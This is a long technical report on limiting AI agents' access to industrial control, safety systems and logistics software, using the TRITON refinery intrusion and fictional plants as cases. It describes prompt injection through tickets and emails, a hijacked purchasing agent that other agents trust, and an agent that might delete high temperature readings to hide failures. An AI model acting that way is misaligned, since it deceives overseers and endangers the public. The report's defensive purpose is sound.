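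Even if each battery had its own agent, a faulty update could make all the agents fail in the same way on the same day if they ran the same model. The operator should count all sites that share a model, an account or an update server as one group, even if each site has a separate cable.

### Can fixed rules bound every command?

Engineers check whether any sequence of permitted commands could still cause harm. The chlorine setpoint passes this test if the filter accepts only values from 0.5 to 1.0, because the agent cannot set a harmful dose however often it changes the value. A dirty chlorine sensor could still lead to overdosing, but that could happen without an agent too.

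The pumping rate is harder to limit. In the earlier example, the agent emptied the tank using only permitted rates. Suppose the works also limits pumping to 100 cubic metres in any two hours. The filters add only 80 cubic metres in that time, so the tank can still lose 20 every two hours and be empty after about eight. A better rule returns control to the PLC whenever the second sensor shows the tank below 40%. The works can then let the agent choose the rate while the tank is above that level.

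The NCSC recommends checking messages against a "known good" model, which accepts only expected structures and values. This works for a setpoint because engineers can describe every good value in one line. Permission to load a new program into a controller fails this test because engineers can't list every good control program. A filter could confirm who signed a program, but not how it would behave in every state of the plant.

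The NCSC also advises that monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over OT. A single agent that reads maintenance tickets, analyses plant data and sends setpoints combines those roles with control. The plant could split the work so that the component that sends setpoints never reads tickets or email. Someone who plants an instruction in a ticket then can't reach that component directly.

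### Can the service run without the agent?

Before approving any new OT connection, the NCSC wants operators to ask whether they could continue working by hand if the connection failed, and whether they have tested the procedure. These questions also matter for agents because staff may need to switch one off. If doing so would stop the service, they may hesitate even when they suspect that something is wrong.

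Chlorine dosing passes because the PLC can return to the operators' setpoint of 0.8 and staff can test the water by hand. Frequency regulation at the 40 batteries fails because nobody can act on a new signal every two seconds. The operator could still use an agent there, but the old fixed program would have to stay installed and take over automatically.

A plant that can run without an agent when it installs one may be unable to two years later, after its experienced operators have retired. Running one shift a month without the agent would reveal the problem and keep staff in practice.

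### One intrusion, several lost safeguards

Layer of protection analysis estimates how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of its cause by the probability that each safeguard fails. For example, a pressure vessel at the fictional chemical plant bursts if the control loop fails, nobody responds to the alarm, the safety instrumented system (SIS) fails and the relief valve sticks.

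| Path to the accident | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Random failures only | 0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| One intrusion defeats control, alarms and SIS | 0.01 a year × 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Same intrusion, but it can't reach the SIS | 0.01 a year × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

In the second path, only the relief valve remains, so the accident is 100 times as frequent as in the first. Keeping the SIS out of the agent's reach lowers that frequency to 1 in a million a year. The total from random failures and intrusions then falls roughly fiftyfold, from about 101 to 2 in a million a year. The plant loses almost nothing, because an agent that optimises energy use doesn't need to change the SIS.

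Most of the inputs are standard. Beedle uses the same figures for the control loop, alarm and relief valve. The control loop's rate reflects a limit in IEC 61511. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, gives that limit as no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year. AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, also uses 0.01 for a relief valve, but its table lists published values from 0.1 to 0.00001, depending on the valve and its service.

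The figure for intrusions has much weaker support. Tantawy and colleagues also assume one in 100 years, but acknowledge the objection that this rate is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to estimate. In their case study, which used a laboratory control system connected to a simulated reactor, the safety system had to reduce the risk of an overflow by a factor of 113 without cyberattacks. With an assumed 0.3% chance of a successful direct attack on the safety system, and a 4.3% chance that an attacker could reach it from the control system, the required factor rose to about 500.

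In the same case study, the plant would miss its target if the chance of a successful direct attack exceeded about 0.7%, even with a safety system that never broke down by itself. Near that point, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the estimate could change the required factor by 80% or more. Tantawy and colleagues intended the numbers only as an illustration, so a plant can't use them to choose a safety system, but they do show why removing the connection is safer than relying on an estimate of the chance of an attack. When the two systems have no link, their security failures become independent again in the equations.

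Beedle gives a rough idea of what the separation might be worth. For an accident that could kill one worker, a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year could justify about £80,000 of further safety spending. At 1 in 100,000, the figure falls to about £4,000. Disconnecting one cable can protect against many accidents, so it may be worth more than £80,000.

### Break-even for commands

Commands at the chemical plant save £400,000 a year beyond what good advice would save. Suppose the worst accident would cost £200m. Commands stop being worthwhile if they raise the yearly probability of that accident by more than:

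£400,000 ÷ £200m = 0.2%

That is one extra accident in 500 years. Only the risk that the agent adds counts. If intruders could already reach the controls through an engineer's remote session, that risk isn't due to the agent, though the plant should still deal with it.

The operator's break-even point is higher if it pays for only part of the damage. If it would lose £20m, and neighbours, customers and taxpayers would bear the other £180m, its own break-even point is £400,000 ÷ £20m, or 2%. That is ten times the 0.2% that applies when the full £200m is counted.

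Suppose the real increase is 1%. The operator gains £400,000 a year and expects to lose £200,000, so allowing commands looks profitable. But the total expected loss is £2m a year, so society is £1.6m a year worse off. The operator could make this mistake even with accurate estimates, because it counts only its own losses.

INL's cost score could have the same effect. It includes the organisation's direct losses and repairs but leaves out legal claims and other reparations. INL's method covers harm to other people in its scores for safety and area affected, so a company that copied only the cost figure into its calculation would leave that harm out. For a fair comparison, the operator should use the whole £200m. It has little financial reason to do so, but regulators and insurers could require it.

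### How far to trust the numbers

The two calculations can give opposite answers. An intrusion that leaves only the relief valve causes the accident in 1 of every 10,000 years. At £200m per accident, that is an expected loss of £20,000 a year, far less than the £400,000 from commands. But the same frequency is 100 times the target of 1 in a million that the company in Beedle's example sets for a worker's death. A plant that looked only at break-even would accept a risk to life that exceeds such a target.

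The relief valve also makes the financial answer less sensitive to the unknown intrusion rate. With the valve in place, the added risk reaches 0.2% only if serious intrusions happen once every five years, whereas without it one every 500 years is enough. A plant can have some confidence that its own rate is below one in five years, but hardly any that it is below one in 500.

The calculation is too optimistic if an intruder can attack many vessels at once. Suppose the plant has 50 similar vessels and an intruder overpressurises them all. If each valve has a 1% chance of sticking, the chance that at least one sticks is about 40%. With one such intrusion in 100 years, the yearly probability of an accident is 0.4%, twice the break-even point. Marszal's review would clear all 50 scenarios because each has a safeguard that nobody can hack. The review therefore also needs to check how many of these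 scenarios one intruder could cause on the same day.

The estimates for ordinary control-loop failures are probably too high. Beedle points out that if each loop really failed dangerously 0.1 times a year, a site with 200 loops would have a dangerous failure every couple of weeks, which is more than most plants see. Failures caused by intrusion may be rarer or more frequent than estimated, and new AI models can change their rate within months.

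Isolation also has risks, including late patches and infected drives. Staff who make every adjustment by hand will sometimes make mistakes that an agent would have avoided. If keeping the agent out raised the yearly probability of the £200m accident by 0.05 percentage points, the break-even point for allowing commands would rise from 0.2% to 0.25%. Most plants don't know the size of this increase either, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

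### Worst consequence or expected loss?

Deciding by worst consequence avoids relying on the probability of an attack, which is the least reliable number. INL's approach doesn't need it because it assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get in. Decisions made this way also last longer. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, notes that the consequences of an accident are the same whether or not a cyberattack caused it, while the likelihood depends partly on attackers' skills, resources and motives. A better AI model can suddenly give more people the necessary skills, but it doesn't change how dangerous a vessel full of toxic gas is.

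Under this method, almost any asset looks unacceptable if the team imagines enough failures at once. The method also ignores benefits, so it can't show whether a £10m safeguard is worth buying. INL addresses this later by asking for a thorough cost-benefit analysis before a plant changes its design.

An expected-loss calculation takes both probability and benefit into account, but it can hide how uncertain the probability is. If the added probability of the £200m accident could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10% a year, the expected loss could be from £20,000 to £20m a year. The £400,000 benefit lies inside that range, so the calculation doesn't show whether the benefit exceeds the expected loss. Expected loss is also an average, which makes it a poor guide for a company that a single accident would bankrupt.

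Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, already combines the two approaches. According to Beedle, it treats a worker's risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 a year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, companies must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The limits cover all the hazards a worker faces, so the target for any single accident must be stricter.

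A similar combination suits agents. The operator should use worst consequence to decide which commands no agent may send, because a wrong probability estimate for those commands could kill people. Expected loss can be used for the rest. For small losses, the operator may not need a probability. If the worst result of a command is £50,000 of spoiled product and the agent saves £400,000 a year, the agent pays for itself even if the loss happens every year.

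### From the tests to an access level

The steps below start with the questions that are easiest to answer and the firmest limits. "Stop at advice" means that a person should check the agent's recommendation against another reading before carrying it out.

1. State what the connection is for. If nobody outside the plant's control network needs data from the asset, assign no connection.
2. Check whether the asset is a protection layer, or can reprogram or switch off one. If so, allow at most data out, through hardware that can't carry a reply.
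3. Assume the agent sends the worst commands possible, and count only safeguards that software can't disable. If someone could die, or the loss would exceed a limit the company set beforehand, stop at advice.
4. Compare the time until irreversible harm with the response time staff achieved in a drill. If neither staff nor a physical safeguard would act in time, stop at advice.
5. Add up everything that the same agent, account or model could command. If the combined harm is too great, divide the access into smaller groups or stop at advice.
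6. Write the fixed rules, then ask engineers to find a permitted sequence that causes harm. If they find one and can't prevent it, stop at advice.
7. Switch the agent off in a drill. If the service can't continue, stop at advice until it can.
8. Multiply the added probability of an accident by the whole loss, including other people's. If the commands aren't worth more than that across the plausible range, stop at advice.
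9. If the command has passed every step, assign checked commands.

Letting an agent issue any command is suitable only for equipment such as a simulator or a disconnected test bench, where a mistake can't hurt anyone and staff can restore everything from a backup. If an asset fails the criteria, staff can modify it and assess it again, as with the analogue trip on Marszal's reactor.

The water works' tank pump is an example of how to apply the steps together. Electricity is cheaper at night, so an agent could save money by moving some pumping to those hours. The pump's speed isn't a protection layer, but the same PLC contains the 10% stop, which is one, so a gateway has to let the agent write only the speed. The float switch protects the pump, and the worst remaining result is a few hours of low pressure in the town. Staff have 48 minutes to respond to the alarm and need 25. The agent controls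 only one site, the PLC takes over below 40%, and an operator can run the pump from its panel.

If the agent saves £8,000 a year and a few hours of low pressure would cost the works and the town £50,000, the break-even point is a 16% yearly chance of the agent causing such an interruption, or about once in six years. Commands are worthwhile below that rate, so the works can assign checked commands. Without the float switch, the pump could burn out and leave the town short of water for weeks. If that exceeded the works' limit, the agent would have to be restricted to advice.

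The NCSC recommends a written business case for every connection to OT. It should record the connection's purpose and benefits, the risks the operator accepts, any new dependencies and the senior person responsible. For an agent, the record should also name the model and the safeguards the decision relies on. If the supplier replaces the model, or someone removes the float switch during a repair, the works must repeat the steps before the agent sends another command.

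## Which control equipment should have no connection to agents

For control equipment, the nine steps let an agent command some setpoints and little else. Most other equipment either protects people and machines or can change something that does, so step 2 limits an agent to a one-way copy of that equipment's data. An agent should have no connection if nobody outside needs the data or if a connection would expose too many other machines.

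### Safety instrumented systems and TRITON

If an agent disabled a safety instrumented system (SIS), the plant would keep running normally until something else went wrong. A vessel might then burst or release toxic gas, with only mechanical safeguards left to prevent it. An SIS is an independent protection layer, so an agent should never write to it, however good the agent's record is.

In 2017, intruders reached the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. They had entered the company's office network by May through a badly configured firewall, and the buffer network between the offices and the plant was also badly configured. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the intruders used a historian server and stolen administrator logins to reach an engineering workstation in the ordinary control system. They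 also reached the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. The safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, which Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* describes as contrary to best practice.

The safety controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex, still had a physical defence. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* explains that they accept a new program only when someone has turned a key to "program". Staff had left at least six controllers in that position. E&E News, which investigated the attack, reports that the intruders could overwrite only those. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) also concludes that the "run" position would have prevented arbitrary changes to the safety logic.

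On 2 June, an early version of the malware, later named TRITON, accidentally tripped one controller and stopped the refinery. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory but found nothing very unusual, and the refinery restarted after a week. The intruders kept their access for two more months. Operators saw alarms showing that controllers were in program mode but dismissed them because their procedures only required them to acknowledge such alarms once a day.

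At 7.43 p.m. on 4 August, six Triconex controllers shut the process down again, this time because their programs failed a consistency check. Each controller has three processors that run the same program and compare results. E&E News reports that the intruders probably hadn't meant to cause a shutdown and wanted to keep hidden access for later.

Nobody was hurt, but the outage lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems low for a company with annual sales of more than $9bn, or about $250m every ten days. Either much of the complex kept running or the estimate leaves out most of the loss. The possible harm was far greater, because the lead investigator thought a toxic gas release or an explosion could have followed.

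Schneider then told customers to keep the key out of "program" except when configuring a controller, and to remove and secure it afterwards. It also told them to isolate safety controllers and their workstations from the rest of the plant. Dragos initially reported that the malware used no flaw in Schneider's products, but Schneider later found a previously unknown one in the controller. The key still mattered, because the intruders could use the flaw only on a controller that would accept a new program. In 2018, the security company FireEye linked the attack to a Russian government research institute with "high confidence".

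Petro Rabigh's safety system shut the plant down when its programs no longer matched, but it did so because the malware contained faults. A version without them might have stayed hidden until the plant needed its safeguards. Dragos says that a compromised safety system isn't dangerous as long as it fails safe, and that causing physical damage takes much more knowledge of the process than causing a shutdown. But *PLCBench* suggests that agents can acquire some of that knowledge by experiment.

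### When a switch protects better than a gap

A network gap blocks only what arrives over a network. Turning a controller's key switch to "run" also stops a program on a visiting technician's infected laptop from reprogramming the controller, so the switch is the better safeguard where people regularly plug in equipment. It still works if someone has forgotten to disconnect a modem.

If a switch physically breaks the circuit needed for writing, no software can override it. If the controller's software only reads the switch's position and then decides what to allow, a flaw in that software could defeat the switch. Operators should ask the manufacturer which kind they have, and whether the "run" position blocks changes to individual values as well as new programs.

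A key gives no protection while an engineer is loading a program. Before turning it, the engineer should disconnect the workstation from every other network. Afterwards, they should compare the loaded program with the approved copy and take the key away. Turning the key back doesn't remove code that is already in the controller. Cisco notes that loading a complete new program would have removed TRITON's code, but staff have to know that they need to load one.

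A mechanical device can protect the plant even when an intruder controls all the electronics. Excess pressure opens a relief valve, and excess shaft speed triggers an overspeed trip. Each device protects against only the hazard it was built for, and it can stick or wear out, so staff have to test it. A network gap protects against more kinds of misuse, including data theft, but it doesn't limit the harm once someone gets across. A plant with a dangerous process should have both.

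### Can safety diagnostics leave without a way in?

Maintenance staff want data from safety systems so they can find a drifting sensor or a slow valve before the plant needs it. Dragos compares four ways to connect a safety system to the rest of a plant.

| Layout | Data available outside | Possible way in | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared network | All of it | Any compromised computer on the control network | Lowest |
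| Read-only firewall | Most of it | A flaw in the firewall | Engineers must go to the safety workstation to make changes |
| Data diode | A one-way copy | None through the diode | Extra equipment; some data may be lost |
| Separate safety network | A few signals, sent through a dedicated card | None over the network | Ordinary control can't use the safety sensors' readings |

A data diode lets data leave the safety network without letting any in. Most diagnostic software, however, sends a device a request and waits for a reply, and the diode would block the request. The plant can solve this with a small computer on the safety side that sends the requests and passes the replies out through the diode. That computer has two-way communication with the safety controllers, so no agent should run on it.

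Many smart sensors use the same pair of wires for diagnostics and configuration, so a maintenance program that checks a safety sensor's health may also be able to change its measuring range. A write-protect switch inside the sensor prevents this. A sensor without one should not be connected to any maintenance system that an agent can use.

A large plant should therefore only send data out, through a diode. A specialist who spots a fault remotely will still have to travel to fix it. Dragos points out that safety programs should change much less often than ordinary control programs, so these visits should be infrequent. For a small system, a diode may not be worth the expense. At the water works, a technician can check the chlorine store's gas detector during a monthly visit, so the gas shut-off needs no connection.

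### Reactor protection and AI that can trip a plant

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when readings such as temperature or neutron levels pass set limits. If it failed when needed, the core could melt and release radioactive material. The recommendation is the same as for an SIS, but it has more legal support in the United States, where a plant's NRC-approved plan can make one-way data flow binding.

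An AI system might react better than fixed logic in some cases. A fixed trip compares a few readings with thresholds, so it can be slow to react to a leak that causes small changes in many readings at once, a pattern that a trained model might recognise earlier. The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators wrote in 2024 that AI could benefit nuclear safety, for example by analysing large volumes of data, according to World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*.

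*Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), the consultancy Adelard's research for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists an AI trip system as a possible application if a conventional system or an operator provides a backup. Adelard rates the risk as high where a failure would seriously affect safety functions and be hard to detect, and says AI may not be feasible for some safety-critical uses. It expects the first acceptable systems in low-integrity applications within one to five years, and critical systems in three to ten.

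Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains why approval is difficult. Engineers can check fixed logic against a written specification, but a trained model has no complete specification of how it should behave. Its reasoning is also hard to inspect, and tests can cover only some of the situations it might encounter. If a model keeps learning during operation, engineers would have to show that every possible change is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

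These reports are consultants' research and don't set ONR policy. ONR's own trial project covered computer vision and data classification (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *ONR awarded quarter of a million pounds to develop AI capability*, 2025), and its findings aren't a formal regulatory position (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Regulatory sandboxing*). An international group of nuclear specialists examined AI for real-time plant monitoring (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, 2026). Neither project focused on letting AI trip a reactor.

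Functional-safety standards are also unsettled. In *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Analog Devices interprets IEC 61508's narrow provision on fault correction as advice against using any AI above the lowest safety integrity level. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safeguards around AI-controlled equipment, but as a technical report it sets no binding requirements. More detailed specifications are still being prepared, and the ISO/IEC comment period on a draft volume of examples closed only in April 2026.

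If a plant's operators do want an AI trip, the safest arrangement lets the AI trigger a shutdown but never prevent one. A fixed, pre-trained model would receive a copy of the sensor data over a one-way link, and its only output would be a single wire to a shutdown input. The conventional trip would keep its own sensors and logic. A faulty or hijacked model could then stop the plant but couldn't keep it running in a dangerous state.

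False trips would still cost money. Suppose a model wrongly stopped the fictional chemical plant once every 10,000 hours, or nearly once a year. If each stop cost ten hours of production at £10,000 an hour, the yearly cost would be about £88,000. Restarting a plant is also hazardous. This arrangement also requires a process that is safe when stopped. It wouldn't suit a power grid, where disconnecting healthy lines can cause the blackout the protection is supposed to prevent.

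### Protective relays

Agents should receive data from protective relays but be unable to send them anything. If an agent set a relay to react too slowly, a short circuit could destroy a transformer or injure someone before the relay cut the power. If it set many relays to react too readily, they could disconnect healthy lines across a region. Either could happen within seconds, too fast for staff to intervene, and the same bad setting could reach hundreds of substations.

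Relays are also easy for an AI model to identify. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model with no engineering documents detected a relay's network traffic and flagged the device as safety-critical, according to Help Net Security.

Utilities have good reasons to manage relays remotely. Suppose a utility has 2,000 substations and changes the settings at each one twice a year. Sending a technician every time, at £500 a visit, would cost £2m a year. Delays could be a bigger problem. If the utility had to change settings at 300 substations before a storm, 30 crews each visiting four sites a day would need two and a half days.

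The utility could avoid most of this cost because many relays can store several groups of settings. Engineers could load and test a normal group and a storm group on site, and control-room staff could then switch between them remotely. Only a new group would require a visit. The utility could also start with its 100 most important substations, where two visits a year would cost £100,000 in total. Some relays enforce the rule physically, because they store new settings only after a technician bridges terminals on the relay.

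The utility could also exclude agents but let its engineers keep full remote access. This option costs least, but it works only if no agent runs on an engineer's laptop or uses an engineer's login. It may be reasonable for small substations, where a wrong setting would affect few customers.

A diode often can't go directly beside the relay, because many relays also receive commands from the control centre to open and close breakers. The utility can instead put the diode between its control network and the agent. The agent could then read fault records and point out a relay that reacted slowly, so that an engineer can investigate.

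### Interlocks and dosing limits for toxic chemicals

An interlock prevents a dangerous combination, such as opening a chlorine valve while the ventilation is off. A dosing limit caps how much of a chemical a plant can add. If an agent could change either, it could poison workers or everyone who drinks the water. Both are protection layers, so the agent shouldn't be able to write to them. It also shouldn't be able to change the limits in the filter that checks its setpoints.

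The water works could enforce its dosing limit physically, with a dosing pump that can't deliver more than 120 grams of chlorine an hour. It normally adds 80 grams an hour to a flow of 40 cubic metres an hour. At that flow, the pump could dose at most 3 milligrams per litre. The US limit for chlorine in drinking water is 4 milligrams per litre, as a yearly average.

Besides limiting the pump's size, the works needs a flow switch that cuts the pump's power when flow falls below 30 cubic metres an hour. The same amount of chlorine makes a stronger dose in less water, and below that flow the pump could exceed 4 milligrams per litre. If the works disconnected in a crisis and supplied only 15 cubic metres an hour, the switch would stop all dosing, so the works would also need a second pump, limited to 45 grams of chlorine an hour, with its own flow switch.

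A fixed limit could also block the much higher dose the works would need in an emergency, for instance if sewage entered the supply. A second dosing line with a locked manual valve would solve this. Someone would have to go to the site to open the valve, which is acceptable for a decision that staff should make rarely and deliberately.

### Engineering workstations and program loading

An agent should have no connection to an engineering workstation or to the path by which programs reach controllers. A workstation can cause as much harm as any machine it can program, and at Petro Rabigh those machines included the safety controllers. Program loading also fails the test on fixed rules, so allowing an agent to send checked commands is not an option.

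This restriction has a serious drawback, because AI can help write, explain and test code. An engineer can still get much of that help by copying the program to a separate computer, letting the agent suggest a change, and trying the result on a simulator or spare controller. Someone who understands the process then reviews every changed line, carries the file to the workstation and loads it while the key is at "program". Adelard warns that AI-generated software can have serious effects during operation if nobody checks it, so the reviewer needs to be as careful as with an unknown contractor's work.

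The copy needs protection too. CISA and ASD's ACSC rank logic diagrams, network diagrams and equipment inventories among the most valuable data for attackers, because these records stay useful for years. A plant with a dangerous process should therefore run a model on its own test computer rather than upload its control programs to a cloud service. Safety and ordinary control should also have separate workstations, so that an infection from routine work can't reach the SIS.

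### Ordinary controllers and setpoints

The worst harm from an ordinary controller can range from a warm office to a runaway reaction, so one rule can't cover the whole class. An agent's access should depend on the worst harm that physical safeguards would still allow. It may send checked commands to change the water works' chlorine setpoint and pump speed because physical safeguards surround both. If a reactor lacks such safeguards, the agent may only give advice on its setpoint. The agent should have no access to programs or protective stops, such as the pump's stop at the 10% level, even when they are in the same PLC.

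A gateway can enforce that separation only if it is on the sole path to the PLC. If an older PLC has a second network port that the plant can't close, the agent should be limited to receiving data until the plant replaces the PLC.

### Operator screens, alarms and historians

An agent that could alter operators' screens could hide a fault until it was too late to act. Alarm limits are often protection layers. Agents should therefore have no write access to operators' screens or alarm limits.

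Operators still need help with alarms. At Petro Rabigh, staff had learned to dismiss the program-mode alarms, which were a real warning, and software that ranked unusual alarms might have drawn attention to them. Adelard puts intelligent alarm systems among the applications with the least direct safety risk. The plant can send a one-way copy of its alarms to an agent and show the agent's ranking on a separate screen. The original list has to stay complete, because an agent that can hide alarms could hide an important one. Adelard also notes that frequent false alarms from an AI system can put operators under strain, so the plant should remove the second screen if it doesn't help.

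A data historian is dangerous mainly because of what it connects to, as the intruders at Petro Rabigh showed. The agent should query a copy outside the plant, and engineers should remove any permission the original has to write to control equipment. The copy may be a few seconds old or lack some records, which doesn't matter for most analysis. Confidentiality is harder to protect because, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out, a model trained on process readings may retain traces of them long after the plant would have deleted the data.

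### Supporting systems

Control equipment depends on systems that operators may not think of as part of the plant, such as the login, clock and backup servers it often shares with the office. An agent that manages office IT may already have administrator rights over all of them.

**Identity servers** control who may log in. An agent that can reset a password or create an account can reach every machine that relies on the server for logins, so the plant's own identity server should have no connection to agents. After intruders were discovered at Petro Rabigh, staff introduced login codes sent by text message, but the intruders had already changed phone numbers in the company's contact lists to redirect the codes, E&E News reports.

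**Time sources** should have no connection to agents because a wrong clock can invalidate certificates, block logins and put alarms in the wrong order. Some relays compare measurements from both ends of a power line and need closely matched clocks. The plant should have its own clock, and agents have no reason to adjust it.

**Backups** are the last resort when other protections fail. If an agent could alter a saved controller program, staff might restore the plant to a dangerous state. The plant should keep at least one copy offline and compare it with the running program after each approved change.

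**Backup power and cooling** often have network cards so that facilities staff can monitor them. Losing power can disable controllers and screens together, while losing cooling takes longer to cause harm. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend managing both from the most critical networks, which rules out commands from an agent in the office. An agent can still read battery health or cabinet temperatures through a one-way link. If one air-conditioning system serves both the offices and the control cabinets, a separate thermostat should start a backup fan when the cabinets get too hot.

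Keeping agents out of these systems usually means giving the plant its own servers. A plant that can't afford all of them should start with the identity server, since control of it gives access to the most other systems, and an offline backup, which costs little.

### Verdicts

In the last column, "rule" means a binding requirement leads to the verdict, "guidance" means official but voluntary advice supports it, and "judgement" means the verdict comes from applying the nine steps.

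| Asset | Access level for agents | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | Data out only, through one-way hardware | Failure could release radioactive material | Rule at US plants whose approved plan requires one-way flow; judgement elsewhere |
| Safety instrumented systems | Data out only, through one-way hardware; no connection if nobody needs the data | Last automatic safeguard | Judgement, supported by IEC 61511's requirement for independence |
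| Protective relays | Data out only | Harm is too fast for staff to stop and can spread across many substations | Judgement |
| Toxic-chemical interlocks and dosing limits | No connection at small sites; otherwise data out only | A change could poison workers or the public | Judgement |
| Engineering workstations and program loading | No connection; agents work on copies elsewhere | Can rewrite controllers and their safeguards | Judgement |
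| Controller programs and protective stops | Data out only | No fixed rule can recognise every safe program, and stops are safeguards | Judgement |
| Ordinary setpoints | Checked commands if they pass every step; otherwise advice | Physical safeguards and fixed limits can contain the harm | Judgement; guidance favours a person in the loop |
| Operator screens and alarm limits | Data out only; agent's ranking on a separate screen | Operators need a true picture to intervene | Judgement |
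| Historians | Data out only, to a copy outside the plant | Can provide a path to control equipment | Guidance |
| Identity servers, time sources and backups | No connection | One change can affect every machine or prevent recovery | Judgement, supported by guidance on isolation |
| Backup power and cooling for control equipment | Data out only | Failure can disable many systems together | Guidance |

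## Which supply-chain systems should have no connection to agents

Planning, ordering and tracking systems exist to pass information between companies, so an air gap would stop most of them from working. A pump controller can run for months without exchanging data with another company, which a booking system can't do. An operator can still block agents from accessing particular parts of these systems, such as a crane's load limit or the record of a container's contents.

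The six tests for plant equipment apply to these parts too, but it helps to ask first whether someone could undo the action. A freight company can withdraw a wrong quote, but it may never recover a container it has released to the wrong lorry. Crowell & Moring notes that the Five Eyes guidance on agents puts reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

### What logistics agents have achieved

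C.H. Robinson, a US company that arranges freight transport, has published figures for several of its agents, including one that answers requests for road-freight prices. The company receives about 600,000 of these requests a year. Staff used to answer 60% to 65% of them, with a response time of 17 to 20 minutes, according to FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?* (2026). The agent answers all of them, each in 32 seconds.

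Other agents handle missed pickups: one contacts the haulier to find out what happened, and another decides what to do next. FreightWaves' *How C.H. Robinson is using AI to fix LTL’s missed pickup problem* reports that the agents carry out 95% of these checks, save more than 350 hours of work a day and have cut unnecessary return trips by 42%. Agents also produce sea freight quotes in two to three minutes, a task that used to take up to three days, according to Logistics Update Africa's *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays*.

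All these figures come from the company, and they mostly measure speed. The road-freight agent answers 210,000 to 240,000 more requests a year than staff did, but that isn't the number of extra shipments, and the figures don't include how often the agent quotes a bad price. Other companies may also get less from agents. C.H. Robinson has 450 engineers writing its own AI tools, and its finance chief expects ready-made tools to only add costs at many businesses.

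These gains depended on access to quotes, phone calls and hauliers' records. None required a command to a crane, a railway signal or a refrigeration unit. On this evidence, a logistics company can benefit from agents while keeping them away from physical equipment.

Access to business systems is also risky because these agents read material from outside the company. One of C.H. Robinson's agents checks port terminals' websites every day and monitors emails for notices of changed fees. Someone could hide an instruction to the agent in such a notice. The company could limit the damage by letting that agent pass on only a terminal's name and a fee. A fixed rule would then compare the new fee with the old one before a second agent used it in a quote.

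### Limits for a purchasing agent

In the Five Eyes example from ASD's ACSC and its partners, other agents had come to trust the outputs of a hijacked purchasing agent. At the fictional water works, a warehouse agent might accept a delivery because the purchasing agent had recorded an order, and a payment agent might then pay because the warehouse agent had accepted it. All three of the works' apparent checks would depend on one false order.

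The guidance suggests that several agents approve decisions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Having several agents approve a decision adds little assurance if they all run on the same model or read the same false order. A person who counts the chlorine cylinders on the lorry provides better evidence.

Fixed limits can contain most of the remaining harm. The water works uses about ten cylinders of chlorine a year. Suppose they cost £400 each, and the ordering system lets the agent buy at most two at a time and 12 a year, from one approved supplier. The agent can then waste at most £4,800 a year. A scale under the cylinders should trigger an alarm when stock runs low, in case the agent orders too little. Only a person should be able to change the supplier's bank details, and only after calling a number the works already has on file.

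### Ports, railways and warehouses

At a container port, terminal software assigns each container a position and a crane to move it. An agent could plan the stacks so that cranes spend less time moving one container to reach another. It can send those moves as checked commands if each crane enforces its own limits. A load sensor stops the hoist when a container is too heavy, and an interlock prevents lifting until all four corner locks have engaged. The agent should have no way to change the sensor or the interlock.

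The port also has to protect its record of container weights, because planners use it to keep heavy containers low in a ship. If the record lists 20 containers at 10 tonnes each when they weigh 25, the ship could carry an extra 300 tonnes near the top of its stacks, even if every crane movement stayed within its limits. The weighing equipment should write to the record directly, and the agent should only read it.

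Railways already separate planning from protection. A controller plans the order of trains, while a system called an interlocking clears a signal only if the points are locked in position and no conflicting route is set. If an agent requested a route that would make two trains collide, the interlocking would block it.

An interlocking doesn't protect against every hazard, though. When people are working on a line, a signaller may block it by hand because the interlocking might otherwise treat it as available. An agent that removed the block to clear a delay could send a train towards the workers. Temporary speed limits on damaged track create a similar problem. An agent should only advise on train movements until the railway can enforce both protections in equipment that the agent can't change.

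In an automated warehouse, an agent can decide which robot fetches which pallet. It should have no access to the emergency stops, the light beams that halt a conveyor when someone steps in, or the robots' speed limits near people. The map of the areas people use needs the same protection. If the agent could redraw that map to shorten a route, the speed limits might no longer apply where people are working, and a robot could drive through a group of workers at full speed.

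### Cold stores, dangerous goods and emergency stock

Suppose a vaccine store has to stay between 2 and 8°C. An agent could save money by cooling the store more when electricity is cheap, and a filter could limit the agent's setpoints to between 3 and 6°C. If the cooling fails at 6°C and the store warms by half a degree an hour, the vaccines reach 8°C after four hours. A separate alarm at 7°C leaves staff two hours to respond. If staff can start a backup unit in that time, it is reasonable to let the agent send commands through the filter.

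The temperature record needs stricter protection than the setpoint. If one agent controls the cooling and keeps the record, the store can't prove that the vaccines stayed cold. An agent that has to reduce rejected deliveries might even delete high readings as apparent errors. A battery-powered logger with its own sensor and memory solves this, as long as the agent receives only a copy of its readings.

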